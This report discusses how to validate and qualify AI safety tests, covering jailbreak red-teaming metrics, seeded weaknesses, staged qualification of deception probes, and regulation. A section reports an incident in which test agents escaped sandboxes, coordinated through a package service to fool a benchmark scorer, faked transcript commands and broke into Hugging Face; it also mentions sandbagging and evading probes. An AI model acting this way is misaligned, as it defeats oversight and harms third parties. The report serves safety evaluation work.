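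The version matters because developers often change the safeguards during testing. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI then updated them several times, so the six-hour result describes an earlier version. The Decoder reports that AISI couldn't verify the final configuration because the version it received had a fault. Testers should also attack the whole product. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends testing the system as well as the model because filters can change what users receive.

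Developers define success differently. Anthropic expects its Claude Fable 5 model to block even penetration testing, a normal part of security work, until the company can limit access to people it trusts. OpenAI lets approved users do some of this work. The same answer could therefore count as a failure on one product and as normal service on another.

The definition also has to match the safety claim. In a public bounty on Fable 5, people made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, according to SC Media. They found no universal jailbreak, but they found two that worked on particular, simpler tasks. That supports a claim that no single method defeats the model's safeguards across all tasks, but it would not support a claim that the model withholds help with every task on a list if those two tasks were on it. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity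 jailbreak, which does not rule out less serious ones.

Without a stopping rule, a developer could keep patching and testing until testers went a week without finding a failure. If testers have a 60% chance of finding a failure in any week and the patches don't reduce it, the developer would still have a 78% chance of at least one week without a finding in the first three. A protocol can allow for patching by separating the work into two stages. In the first, testers and developers find and fix as many failures as they can. In the second, the developer freezes the safeguards and the testers use up a fixed budget.

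### Hours, success rates and counts of failures

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) measures safeguards by how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak. For biological misuse, this took 10 minutes on one leading system and more than 7 hours on another released six months later. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so a pass/fail result would not have shown this improvement.

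Expert hours also measure something close to a safeguard's purpose, since many attackers will give up if the work takes long enough. But AISI thinks a novice would need far longer than its experts did, and a novice could also copy a published jailbreak. In the 10-minute case, the tester only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness.

Each of those times comes from a single search. If an expert is equally likely to succeed in any hour, a first success after 7 hours is compatible with a true average time to success of about 2 to 280 hours (95% confidence interval). A protocol should therefore have several testers search separately and report all their times, including those of testers who ran out of time before succeeding.

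The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends on the kind of request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's red-team lead described a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A developer can't use the 5-hour figure to support a claim about those other requests.

FAR.AI measures effort by estimating how much money an attacker would spend to find a first universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI ran the same attacks under the same conditions on all four models it tested, so the comparison is fair. But the estimates apply to its own toolkit, and for some models, adding expert knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

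An attack success rate, the share of attacks or harmful requests that succeed, is most useful for comparing two versions of the same safeguards. OpenAI's best automated jailbreak for GPT-5.6 got the model to complete 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks when OpenAI first tried it, and 0% after further fixes. The drop shows that the fixes worked against that jailbreak, but it is weaker evidence that they would stop new ones. AISI expected more testing to find jailbreaks similar to those it had already reported.

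Engineers repairing the safeguards will care more about the number of distinct failures. That number rises with the hours spent testing and depends on how testers group what they find. If ten wordings exploit the same gap, one tester might report ten failures and another might report one.

### When success rates cannot be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing success rates. The two rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each must estimate its quantity accurately. Comparing rates that fail the first condition is like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

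One study they examined had reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreaking method and 31% for a rival. The new method had 392 tries at each harmful request and succeeded if any of them worked, while the rival had only one try. Extra tries raise this rate just as they raise a benchmark score. If each try has a 1% chance of working, at least one of 392 will work about 98% of the time. The new method may still have been better, but those two rates aren't enough to establish that.

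The same problem affected a large comparison of 17 jailbreaking methods. On one older model, plain requests with no jailbreak had succeeded 31% of the time with one try each. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave plain requests 50 tries, the success rate was 83%, close to the 88% reported for the best specialised method. They used a different grader and different settings, so that gap is approximate.

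The requests used to test for harmful answers must also be harmful themselves. The same comparison reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models for requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests clearly broke OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were acceptable. Many of the reported successes may therefore have been answers that OpenAI would allow.

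Grading errors can make two equally safe models appear to differ in safety, even if the grader is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of all attacks succeed on each model and the grader is right 80% of the time, yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. The grader mislabels 30% of failed attacks as successes on the first model and only 16% on the second, but it also detects more of the real successes on the first, so its overall accuracy is the same on both. Developers should therefore check the grader separately on each model.

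The choice of attacks can also favour the newer model. On a fixed set of the most severe biological attacks, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 98.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both without the filters that customers face. OpenAI had generated the set with attacker models instructed to break its earlier models, and it says it expected those models to score low. The 88-point gap therefore exaggerates an improvement that is probably real. A fairer test would give fresh attackers the same budget against each model. OpenAI also ran a test with attackers that adapt to the model's answers, and reported the results by number of attempts.

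### Learning something when testers find nothing

Four private red teams found no jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that the safeguards should block while leaving the model competent at the task. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with developing cyberattacks, and OpenAI then tried to fix them. The automated searches may have used different criteria, but the private teams' result clearly didn't mean that there were no jailbreaks to find.

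Knowing how many hours testers spent helps somewhat in interpreting a clean result. If every hour of the Fable 5 bounty had the same chance of producing a universal jailbreak, finding none in 1,000 hours would suggest, with 95% confidence, that finding one takes more than about 330 hours on average. But bounty hunters probably repeat one another's ideas, and an hour of their testing may be much less effective than an hour of AISI's. To interpret a clean result, we need to know whether these testers would have found a weakness if there had been one.

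Organisers can measure this by seeding, or planting known weaknesses in a private copy of the system and counting how many the testers find. A developer could restore some of the gaps it has fixed, using records such as the old jailbreaks OpenAI keeps to check that they no longer work. The restored gaps must be new to the testers, and the planted weaknesses should vary in difficulty.

Suppose the testers find 8 of 10 planted weaknesses and 12 natural ones. If natural weaknesses are as easy to find as planted ones, those 12 are about 80% of all the natural weaknesses, so there are about 15 in total and about 3 have not been found.

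Seeding also helps interpret a test that finds nothing. Suppose there was an even chance that the system had a serious natural weakness. If testers who recover 80% of weaknesses find none, that chance falls to about 17%. However, a recovery rate estimated from only 10 planted weaknesses is uncertain. If testers found 8 of them, the true rate could be as low as 44%, and the chance of a serious weakness would then be about 36%. If the planted weaknesses are easier to find than natural ones, the result will look more reassuring than it should, a problem that also affects model organisms.

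Running two independent teams avoids the need to plant anything. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. Together they know of 20 + 15 − 10 = 25. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, or half. If it also found half of all the weaknesses, its 15 imply a total of 30:

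estimated total = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

About 5 weaknesses would then remain undiscovered. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance alone makes the estimate uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 25 to 36.

The calculation assumes that the teams' findings are independent, so that the second team is no more likely to find a weakness the first team found than one the first team missed. This will often be false because some weaknesses are obvious to everybody. The two lists then overlap too much, and the estimate is too low. If the teams use different methods or divide the system between them, the lists overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

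The estimate can be far too low. Suppose 10 weaknesses are so obvious that both teams find them all, and another 100 are hard to find. The first team finds 10 of the hard ones and the second finds 5. There is a 58% chance that these two sets don't overlap, which would give the result above. The estimate would still be 30, but the true total would be 110. Red-teamers read the same research and try the same published jailbreaks, so it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

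The organisers also have to decide which findings count as the same weakness. If they had matched only 8 findings, the estimate would have been 37.5. Someone outside both teams should do the matching, using rules written in advance. If both teams find nothing, the formula gives no answer, so a developer who expects a clean result would need seeding.

A body could reasonably qualify a protocol now for finding weaknesses before release or for comparing two versions of a product's safeguards. It should ask for a measured recovery rate before letting anyone use a failure to find weaknesses as evidence that the safeguards will hold.

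### How financial regulators do it

Banks have worked under rules for red-teaming since 2014, when the Bank of England launched CBEST. Specialists first study who might attack a bank and how. Accredited testers then imitate those attacks on the bank's live systems, and only a small control group inside the bank knows about the test. The European Central Bank followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, a similar framework that national authorities can choose to adopt. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, makes such tests compulsory for selected financial institutions, normally at least every three years.

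The detailed EU rules specify several elements in the table above. The active attack must last at least 12 weeks. An outside team normally needs a manager with five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. If the testers get stuck, the control group can help them past one defence so that they can test the next, and the testers record this help. An AI developer could do the same by switching off one filter to see whether the others still work.

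After the test, the authority attests that the institution followed the required procedure, so authorities in other EU countries can accept the test without asking for another. The attestation does not certify that the institution is secure. A qualified AI protocol could work the same way, with governments accepting how a developer ran the exercise but judging the findings themselves.

These schemes do less to establish how good the testers are. Years of experience are an indirect measure of skill, and the nuclear industry found that even certified examiners often failed a retest. The Bank of England has published summaries of common CBEST findings, such as weak control of passwords and access, and slow detection of intruders. These summaries help other banks decide what to fix, but they can't show what share of the weaknesses the testers found. Seeding systems with known weaknesses would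 allow that share to be estimated.

### Standards for AI red-teaming

AI has no rulebook as detailed as these. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessors design their studies differently because there are no technical standards for testing frontier capabilities, and that this makes the results hard to compare.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have started work on TS 42119-7, a technical specification for AI red-teaming. The project dates from April 2025 and will cover terms, objectives, and methods for planning and carrying out an exercise. The German standards body DIN lists it in *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* as an approved work item, which is an early stage. No finished version seems to have appeared.

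A related specification, TS 42119-8, covers the assessment of AI systems that generate text. SmartCitiesWorld reported that Singapore proposed it to standardise benchmarking and red-teaming methods. It is also an approved work item, and ISO/IEC records that a working group has prepared a draft. The published part of the series (ISO/IEC, 2025) is a general guide to applying existing software-testing standards to AI.

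HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard* says the European security standard ETSI EN 304 223 already calls for security testing before release and encourages developers to use independent testers. HackerOne sells such testing, so it has an interest in promoting the requirement.

ISO and IEC intend their red-teaming document to apply to any AI technology. Guidance that broad is unlikely to specify how many expert hours are needed to support a claim about biological weapons, or what counts as dangerous help. A body that wanted to qualify a protocol for frontier models would have to decide both itself.

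## Stages of recognition, expiry and requalification

Many AI safety tools have enough evidence for one use but not for another. For instance, a probe can help staff choose which transcripts to read, but it can't establish that a model is honest. If a qualification body could only answer yes or no, it would have to reject most of these tools or accept them too early. Biomarker developers face the same problem, and some want the FDA to recognise a biomarker in stages. An AI scheme could copy that idea, but it would also need expiry dates, because AI models change within months.

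### Four tiers in place of one decision

The FDA currently does not formally recognise a biomarker until the requestor has completed all three submissions. "It's like all of your eggs are in that basket," Lauren Oliva of the drug company Biogen said, as quoted in Pink Sheet's *Tiered, Risk-Based Approach Could Increase US FDA Biomarker Qualification Utility*. Evidence usually comes in pieces from different people. An equipment maker can prove that an assay is accurate, but clinicians have to find out whether the result matters for patients. Rasika Kalamegham of Genentech said that under a tiered system, each party could contribute its part and leave the next step to somebody else.

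The white paper from Friends of Cancer Research proposes four tiers. Tier 1, tool validation, requires proof that the measuring method is accurate and reproducible. Researchers could then use the method to collect data in trials. Tier 2, exploratory recognition, requires early clinical evidence and a plausible biological reason for the biomarker to matter. Companies could then use the biomarker for exploratory analyses.

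Tier 3, development qualification, requires clinical evidence that the biomarker is associated with the outcome. Companies could then use the biomarker for low-risk and moderate-risk purposes in any drug programme, such as choosing which patients to enrol, and for high-risk purposes within a single programme. Tier 4, full qualification, requires consistent results across studies or populations. Any company could then rely on the biomarker for its stated context of use, even as a surrogate endpoint, without proving it again.

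A requestor could enter at whichever tier its evidence supports and stay there. Friends of Cancer Research would also place a biomarker in tier 3 if the FDA had already relied on it in reviewing a single drug. Congress would have to amend Section 507 first, because the law defines qualification as one decision on a complete package. No such law covers AI tests, so a new scheme could have tiers from the start.

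The main danger is that people will treat recognition at a low tier as general approval. Doctors did something similar when they prescribed flecainide for benign extra heartbeats, a use the FDA had not included on the label. Each tier therefore needs a list of forbidden uses as well as permitted ones.

### An illustrative version for AI tests

The table adapts the four tiers to AI tests as an illustration. No government or laboratory has adopted these stages or expiry dates.

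| Stage | Entry evidence | Permitted uses | Forbidden uses | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool validation | A second team runs the locked tool and gets nearly the same results | Research, and publishing results with their margins of error | Any safety claim or release decision | 24 months |
| 2. Exploratory recognition | The tool detects known cases, such as planted behaviours, better than a simpler method does | Finding leads and prompting further tests | Dropping or reducing any other check | 12 months |
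| 3. Development qualification | Error rates for a named model, at the chosen cut-off, with the people who will use the tool | One stated decision about that model, at one laboratory | Use on other models, or treating a clear result as enough to show safety | 6 months, or when the laboratory replaces the model |
| 4. Full qualification | Blind trials on many models from several developers | The same decision at any laboratory, for a stated class of models, after a local check | Anything outside the context of use | 12 months |

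Stage 1 lasts longest because a locked tool keeps working the same way, even if its results become less useful. Stage 3 is the shortest because its evidence comes from one model. Stage 4 can last longer than stage 3 because its evidence covers many models and each new model must pass a local check. As in the biomarker proposal, the amount of evidence required within a stage should rise with the stakes. At stage 4, a benchmark that could clear a model for release would need much more evidence than a probe that sets a reading order.

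One part of the biomarker proposal doesn't apply to AI safety tests. When the FDA accepts a biomarker in a drug review, its own experts have examined the evidence. A laboratory may have used a test in its own release decisions without any outside review, so that use shouldn't be enough to place the test at stage 3.

### One probe, stage by stage

The following case uses invented numbers. A laboratory wants to use an activation probe to decide which transcripts its staff read first. Its chat model has a million conversations a month, and in about 100 of them it deliberately misleads the user. Staff can read 1,500 flagged transcripts a month.

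For stage 1, two teams run the frozen probe on the same 10,000 transcripts, and their results differ on only three. For stage 2, independent organisers use five methods to train 20 copies of the model to mislead users, and collect 100 deceptive transcripts for each method. The probe flags 340 of the 500 (68%), ranging from 85 for the easiest method to 45 for the hardest. It does better than a simpler monitor that reads only the text, which flags 55% with the same rate of false alarms.

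The qualification body sets two limits for stage 3. The probe may flag no more than 1.5 in every 1,000 customer conversations, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity must be at least 50%. When the laboratory tries the probe on 50,000 customer conversations, the probe flags 200, or 4 in every 1,000. At that rate staff would receive 4,000 transcripts a month. Many of the false alarms are stories in which a customer had asked the model to play a liar, and the earlier test sets did not include such stories.

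The probe therefore fails stage 3. It keeps its stage 2 status, because the failure doesn't contradict the evidence that it can find leads. The body publishes the result and the reason for it. The laboratory can't adjust the probe until it passes on the same 50,000 conversations, since that would repeat the Duke team's mistake of fitting a test to the answers. Instead, the laboratory adds fiction to the probe's training data, locks the result as version 2, repeats the first two stages and asks for fresh test data.

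Version 2 flags 53 of 50,000 new conversations, or about 1,060 in a million. It flags 180 of 300 known lies that investigators drew out of the unmodified model, a sensitivity of 60% (95% interval 54% to 66%). Staff recognise 162 of those 180 as lies, so the whole process catches 54%. In a normal month, staff would read 1,060 transcripts and find about 54 real cases, whereas they would usually find none in the same number of transcripts chosen at random.

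For stage 4, the laboratory asks the body to qualify its method of making probes. Teams at five developers follow the written method on 14 models, and every probe meets both limits. With no failures in 14, the body can be 95% confident that the method works on at least about 80% of similar models, and the local check is meant to catch any models on which it fails.

| Month | Test | Result | Status afterwards |
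|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Two teams score the same transcripts | 3 disagreements in 10,000 | Stage 1 |
| 3 | Transcripts from models with planted deception | 68% flagged | Stage 2 |
| 5 | Customer conversations | 4 in 1,000 flagged, against a limit of 1.5 | Fails stage 3, stays at stage 2 |
| 8 | Version 2 on fresh conversations and known lies | About 1 in 1,000 flagged; 60% sensitivity | Stage 3 |
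| 14 | Renewal with 300 new lies | 59% sensitivity | Stage 3 for six more months |
| 16 | The method on 14 models | All meet both limits | Stage 4 |
| 18 | The laboratory fine-tunes its model | 41% sensitivity, then 58% after a repair | Stage 4 continues |
| 22 | The laboratory launches a new type of model | 33% sensitivity | Suspended for the new model |

Even at stage 4, the laboratory can't use the probe to declare a model honest. Staff would still miss nearly half of the lies.

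### What ends a qualification

A fixed expiry date forces a review even if nobody has noticed a problem. Some events should end a qualification sooner, and the body should define them when it grants the status, so that nobody has to argue about them during a release.

The new model in month 22 is an example of a change of class. Its developer might have used far more computing power than the makers of the validated models, or changed how the model reasons before it answers. The qualification would still be valid for older models. A developer could apply to extend it to the new class, but the evidence from the old class would not be enough.

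Saturation occurs when models score so high that a test can no longer tell them apart. A test used to rule out danger can no longer do so much earlier, once models reach the score meant to indicate danger. By 2025, leading models had already outscored virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. A body that recognizes tests could still let developers use such a test on small models, or to detect a sudden loss of ability that might indicate sandbagging.

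Training on the test can make a model look more capable than it is. A body could suspend the test if the gap between scores on old and new questions exceeds a set limit. Training against a probe is more dangerous, because a model rewarded for keeping the probe's score low may learn to deceive in a way the probe doesn't detect. Any use of the probe's scores in training should therefore end the probe's qualification for that model.

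Any test that assumes a model behaves normally becomes weaker when models recognise more often that they are being tested, as Claude Opus 4.6 did compared with Opus 4.5. The body could record how often models recognised the test during validation and require a new study once that rate had risen by, say, 10 percentage points. A probe run on ordinary customer conversations depends less on this assumption, though its validation may still use artificial cases.

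Incidents can also end a qualification, and they may expose an assumption that nobody had written down.

### When the test environment failed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent must use a specified weakness to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep them away from the internet and each other. Some agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

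*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed what happened. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages in a service that supplied software packages to the sandboxes. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents mostly wanted to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, 30–40% of the tasks by one estimate in the investigation.

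OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the company had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand. The agents got past it by combining previously unknown weaknesses in the package service, and other assumptions about the test also failed.

| Assumption | What happened | A check that could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can't reach the internet | They made the package service send requests for them | Attack the sandbox with the strongest available model before each series of tests |
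| Each agent works alone | About 1,200 shared a message board | Search shared services for unexpected files |
| The tasks have solutions | OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board | Confirm a working solution to each task, and let agents report that a task is impossible |
| The transcript records what the agent did | About 7% of the transcripts examined contained faked commands | Keep a second record outside the agent's reach |
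| Staff will notice misbehaviour | OpenAI's monitors of the models' reasoning did not run on these tests | Refuse to count a result from an unmonitored run |

These failures could distort a score in either direction. An agent that used other agents' discoveries could look more capable than it would be alone. Agents had also worked out how to generate flags without breaking into anything, and OpenAI's grader didn't check how an agent had obtained one. But some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, which could make the model look less capable. Correcting the average score would require knowing how many agents did each of these things.

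Wijk and colleagues found only faked commands that were small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. They had six days on site and relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) lists attacks on the systems used to assure safety as a separate risk. Its scenarios were hypothetical, but OpenAI's agents carried out such an attack when they tampered with their transcripts.

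If ExploitGym had been a qualified test, the body should have suspended it wherever a laboratory used a similar sandbox. It would also have had to decide which earlier results to recheck. An agent left the first message during a training run on 12 May, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed such activity in late May, but the company's security alert did not come until 19 July. Any test that relied on the same package service in those ten weeks would be in doubt.

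A suspension could last some time. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Meanwhile, laboratories could use the test at stage 2, as a source of leads. To requalify the test, the developer would have to fix the failed assumptions and show that it works in the new environment. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Responders are expected to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

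The incident is weaker evidence about how these models behave in ordinary use. When OpenAI repeated the tests with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the models' tendency to compromise its systems could fall more than a hundredfold. A low rate of this behavior in a product is also not evidence that a bare test environment is safe.

### Changes agreed in advance

If every small change to a model required a fresh decision, laboratories would spend most of their time reapplying. Makers of medical devices that use AI can avoid this by including a predetermined change control plan when they ask the FDA to authorise a device. The plan lists changes the company expects to make later. If the company makes a listed change by the agreed method and meets the agreed criteria, it doesn't need to ask again. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined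 Change Control Plan* (2025).

FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) describes the three parts of a plan: a description of each change, the methods for developing and testing it, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The webinar's example is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The company may retrain the software to work faster, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. It has to apply again to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan doesn't mention the dose. It would generally also have to apply again if a listed change failed its criteria.

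The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that, under the FDA's 2024 draft for all devices, a plan generally can't cover a change that needs new clinical data or adds a new group of patients. The equivalent for an AI test would be a new class of models.

Companies have started to use these plans. The makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, updated it under one. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on locked test data from patients whose records were not used to train it. But only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

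The device maker controls the product that changes. With an AI test, the tool may stay the same while the model being tested changes, so the plan has to list changes to the model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured which changes matter for probes. Duan trained probes on two small open models to detect harmful requests, personal data and two other things, then froze the probes, updated the models in 12 ways and retested the probes.

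Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs fewer computing resources to run, did little damage to the probes. A probe's AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect) fell by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning caused a drop that large in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Probes for personal data degraded the most, while those for requests a model should refuse hardly degraded.

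For harmful requests, the median fall in AUC across all updates was only 0.024, but with false alarms held to 1%, the share of cases the probes caught fell by 10 percentage points. A change plan should therefore set limits on performance measured at the cut-off the laboratory uses.

Most of the damage was repairable. The information was still in the activations but had shifted, and Duan corrected for the shift without new labelled examples. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. Both models were small and the fine-tuning was light, so larger changes to a frontier model may be harder to repair. The result also complicates the use of model organisms, which researchers usually make by fine-tuning. A probe may miss a planted lie because the training shifted the activations, even if it would catch the same lie in the original model.

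With this evidence, an illustrative plan for the invented probe might look like this.

| Change to the model | What the laboratory does | Condition for keeping the qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Reruns the frozen probe on known lies and honest conversations | Both stage 3 limits still met |
| Fine-tuning | Repairs the probe, then tests it on fresh transcripts | Both limits met, and sensitivity no more than 5 points below the original 60% |
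| New standing instructions or filters | Counts flags in a week of customer conversations | No more than 1.5 flags in 1,000 |
| A new base model, or training that uses the probe's scores | Applies again | The plan doesn't cover this |

In month 18, the laboratory fine-tuned its model and sensitivity fell to 41%. After the repair it was 58%, which is within the plan. The laboratory has to compare each result with the original 60%, not with the previous version's result. Otherwise, small losses could add up over several updates, and the laboratory would not have to reapply until the probe failed the 50% limit. The FDA similarly expects companies to compare each changed device with the unmodified one and to assess the combined effect of all the changes.

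### Release cycles and what can be reused

The FDA's timetable for qualifying biomarkers would be far too slow for AI tests. A typical biomarker project needs more than four years to reach its final submission. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra and then to GPT-6.2 Astra between July and November 2026. At that pace, it would release about 20 more models before a test that entered the process now reached its final submission.

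It would be better to do the slow work once and keep the check on each model short than to hurry each decision. Barrett and colleagues warn that pressure to work faster leads to less scrutiny of safety-critical systems. Known lies, private test questions, instructions for making model organisms and the organisation of a blind trial can be reused for many models, as long as any that need to be secret stay secret. Much of the work on an uplift trial, such as designing the tasks and training the judges, is also reusable. Error rates, cut-offs and elicitation results still have to be checked for each model.

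A probe seemed to belong among the parts that a laboratory must remake each time, because two models represent the same idea with different activations. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found a partial way round this. They gave every model the same few hundred example texts, called anchors. They then described each new text by how far its activations are from those of each anchor, measured as an angle:

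distance(*x*, *a*) = arccos[ *g*(*x*) · *g*(*a*) / (|*g*(*x*)| |*g*(*a*)|) ]

Here *g*(*x*) is the list of a model's activations for the text *x*, and *g*(*a*) is the list for an anchor *a*. With 300 anchors, every text becomes a list of 300 distances, whatever the size of the model. A probe trained on one model's distances can therefore work on another model's distances without labelled examples from the second model.

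On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their advantage over guessing, but some losses were large. On one set of general-knowledge questions, probes that predicted the right answer had an AUC of 0.962 on their own model and 0.959 on others. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the AUC fell from 0.891 to 0.725, so the probes lost about 40% of their advantage. Transfer sometimes failed even when a probe trained on the new model could easily detect the same property.

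Bakker and Louizos tested models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and none of their tasks involved deliberate lies. A laboratory could use a transferred probe at stage 2 on the day it launches a model, then validate it properly over the following weeks. It couldn't skip the local check, because the method provides no way to tell in advance which transfers will fail.

### What use in the field can confirm

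Once a laboratory uses a qualified test every day, it collects far more data than any trial would. Some of this data can correct mistakes in the original validation, but there are limits to what it can establish. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how people have misread similar data about driverless cars. California collected reports of how often human drivers took over from a car's software during testing. These figures don't reliably rank companies by safety, because the companies tested on different roads and reported in different ways. A federal crash database doesn't record how far each company's cars drove, so a company with more crashes may just have more cars.

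Lin and colleagues identify several gaps between such data and a claim about safety. The recorded event may not represent the ability in question, the number of opportunities for the event may be unknown, or the conditions may differ from those in the claim. The people who collect the data may also decide what counts. Their paper is a conceptual argument based on one industry and does not measure how often these gaps lead to wrong conclusions, but each could affect the invented probe.

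Field data would measure the probe's false alarms well, because staff read every flagged transcript, but would measure missed lies much less well. With 60% sensitivity, the probe misses 40 lies in a million conversations. If staff also read 1,000 random unflagged transcripts a month, they would find a missed lie about once every two years.

The number of confirmed lies is also ambiguous. If it fell from 54 a month to 18, the model might have become more honest, or the probe's sensitivity might have dropped from 60% to 20%. To tell these apart, the body could secretly add 30 known lies to each month's transcripts, as seeded red-team exercises do. The probe would flag about 18 of them if its sensitivity were still 60%, but only about 6 if it had dropped to 20%.

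A single incident can refute a claim more easily than months without one can confirm it. The break-in at Hugging Face was enough to show that OpenAI's sandbox didn't contain its agents. Real incidents also provide natural test cases, which are otherwise hard to find. When OpenAI applied its current monitoring system to records of the break-in, it concluded that the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used the same incident to improve the system's detection of this kind of behaviour, so the system may do worse on an unfamiliar incident. Developers can use records of an incident to build the next version of a monitor or to validate it, but they shouldn't use the same records for both.

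The developer usually holds the best field data and also has a stake in the results. Lin and colleagues suggest independent replication and controlled access to the data rather than excluding developers, because outsiders often lack the records needed for a meaningful comparison. For the probe, the qualification body could choose the seeded lies and keep the list, so that neither the staff who read the transcripts nor their managers know which lies were seeded.

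## Who would decide, who would pay, and the case against

The qualification body that set limits for the invented probe and kept its list of seeded lies has no real counterpart. Governments increasingly require developers to evaluate their models, or propose to, but they rarely say which evaluations are good enough. A qualification body could decide which ones are, if people trusted its decisions and somebody paid for the work.

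### What current rules require

The European Union comes closest to asking for validated tools. Its AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how they can comply. Under the Code, evaluations need internal validity (the result doesn't come from a fault in the method), external validity and reproducibility. Analytical validation would cover most of what internal validity and reproducibility require, and outcome validation addresses external validity.

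*AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026) notes that the EU has not specified which methods would satisfy its rules. The Code is formally voluntary, but the Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the European Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to it. The Commission's AI Office could therefore announce that it accepts a particular tool as rigorous for a stated use. Developers could still argue for other methods, as drug companies do for biomarkers that the FDA has not qualified, and a court would not have to agree with the AI Office.

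The Code is equally vague about outside evaluators' access, which should be "appropriate". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. Evaluators can question the model at the first level, see some of its internal data at the second, and examine and retrain the whole model at the third. A context-of-use statement could cite one of these levels instead of describing the access from scratch.

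California's frontier AI law, SB 53, leaves more to the developer. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, but it chooses its own tests. Ziosi and a dozen others explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that the law relies on companies to design and disclose their own practices while government bodies check their claims. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law lacks standards and a robust requirement for outside verification. A developer could still use SB 53 to make an internal qualification scheme binding by promising in its framework to clear models only with qualified tools, because breaking that promise could violate the law.

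In September 2026 California enacted two laws about those who check AI developers' claims. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may assess whether a developer's internal controls comply with state law. The governor approved SB 813 on 9 September, according to the official text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

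An earlier version of SB 813 was closer to a qualification scheme. Under that version, a state commission would have published standards, procedures and criteria for assessing AI systems, according to a California Assembly analysis. BSA, the software industry's trade association, welcomed amendments that removed the commission and made clear that developers need not hire an auditor. California will therefore approve verifiers but not the tools they use.

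Illinois went further by requiring annual outside audits of major developers, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. Those auditors will have to judge whether a developer's tests support its claims. A public list of qualified tools and their limits would save each auditor from evaluating the same tools again.

Australia's proposed AI Standards legislation would require frontier developers to accept independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. Mills reported in November that the legislation had not passed and that neither Australia nor the EU had specified acceptable evaluation methods.

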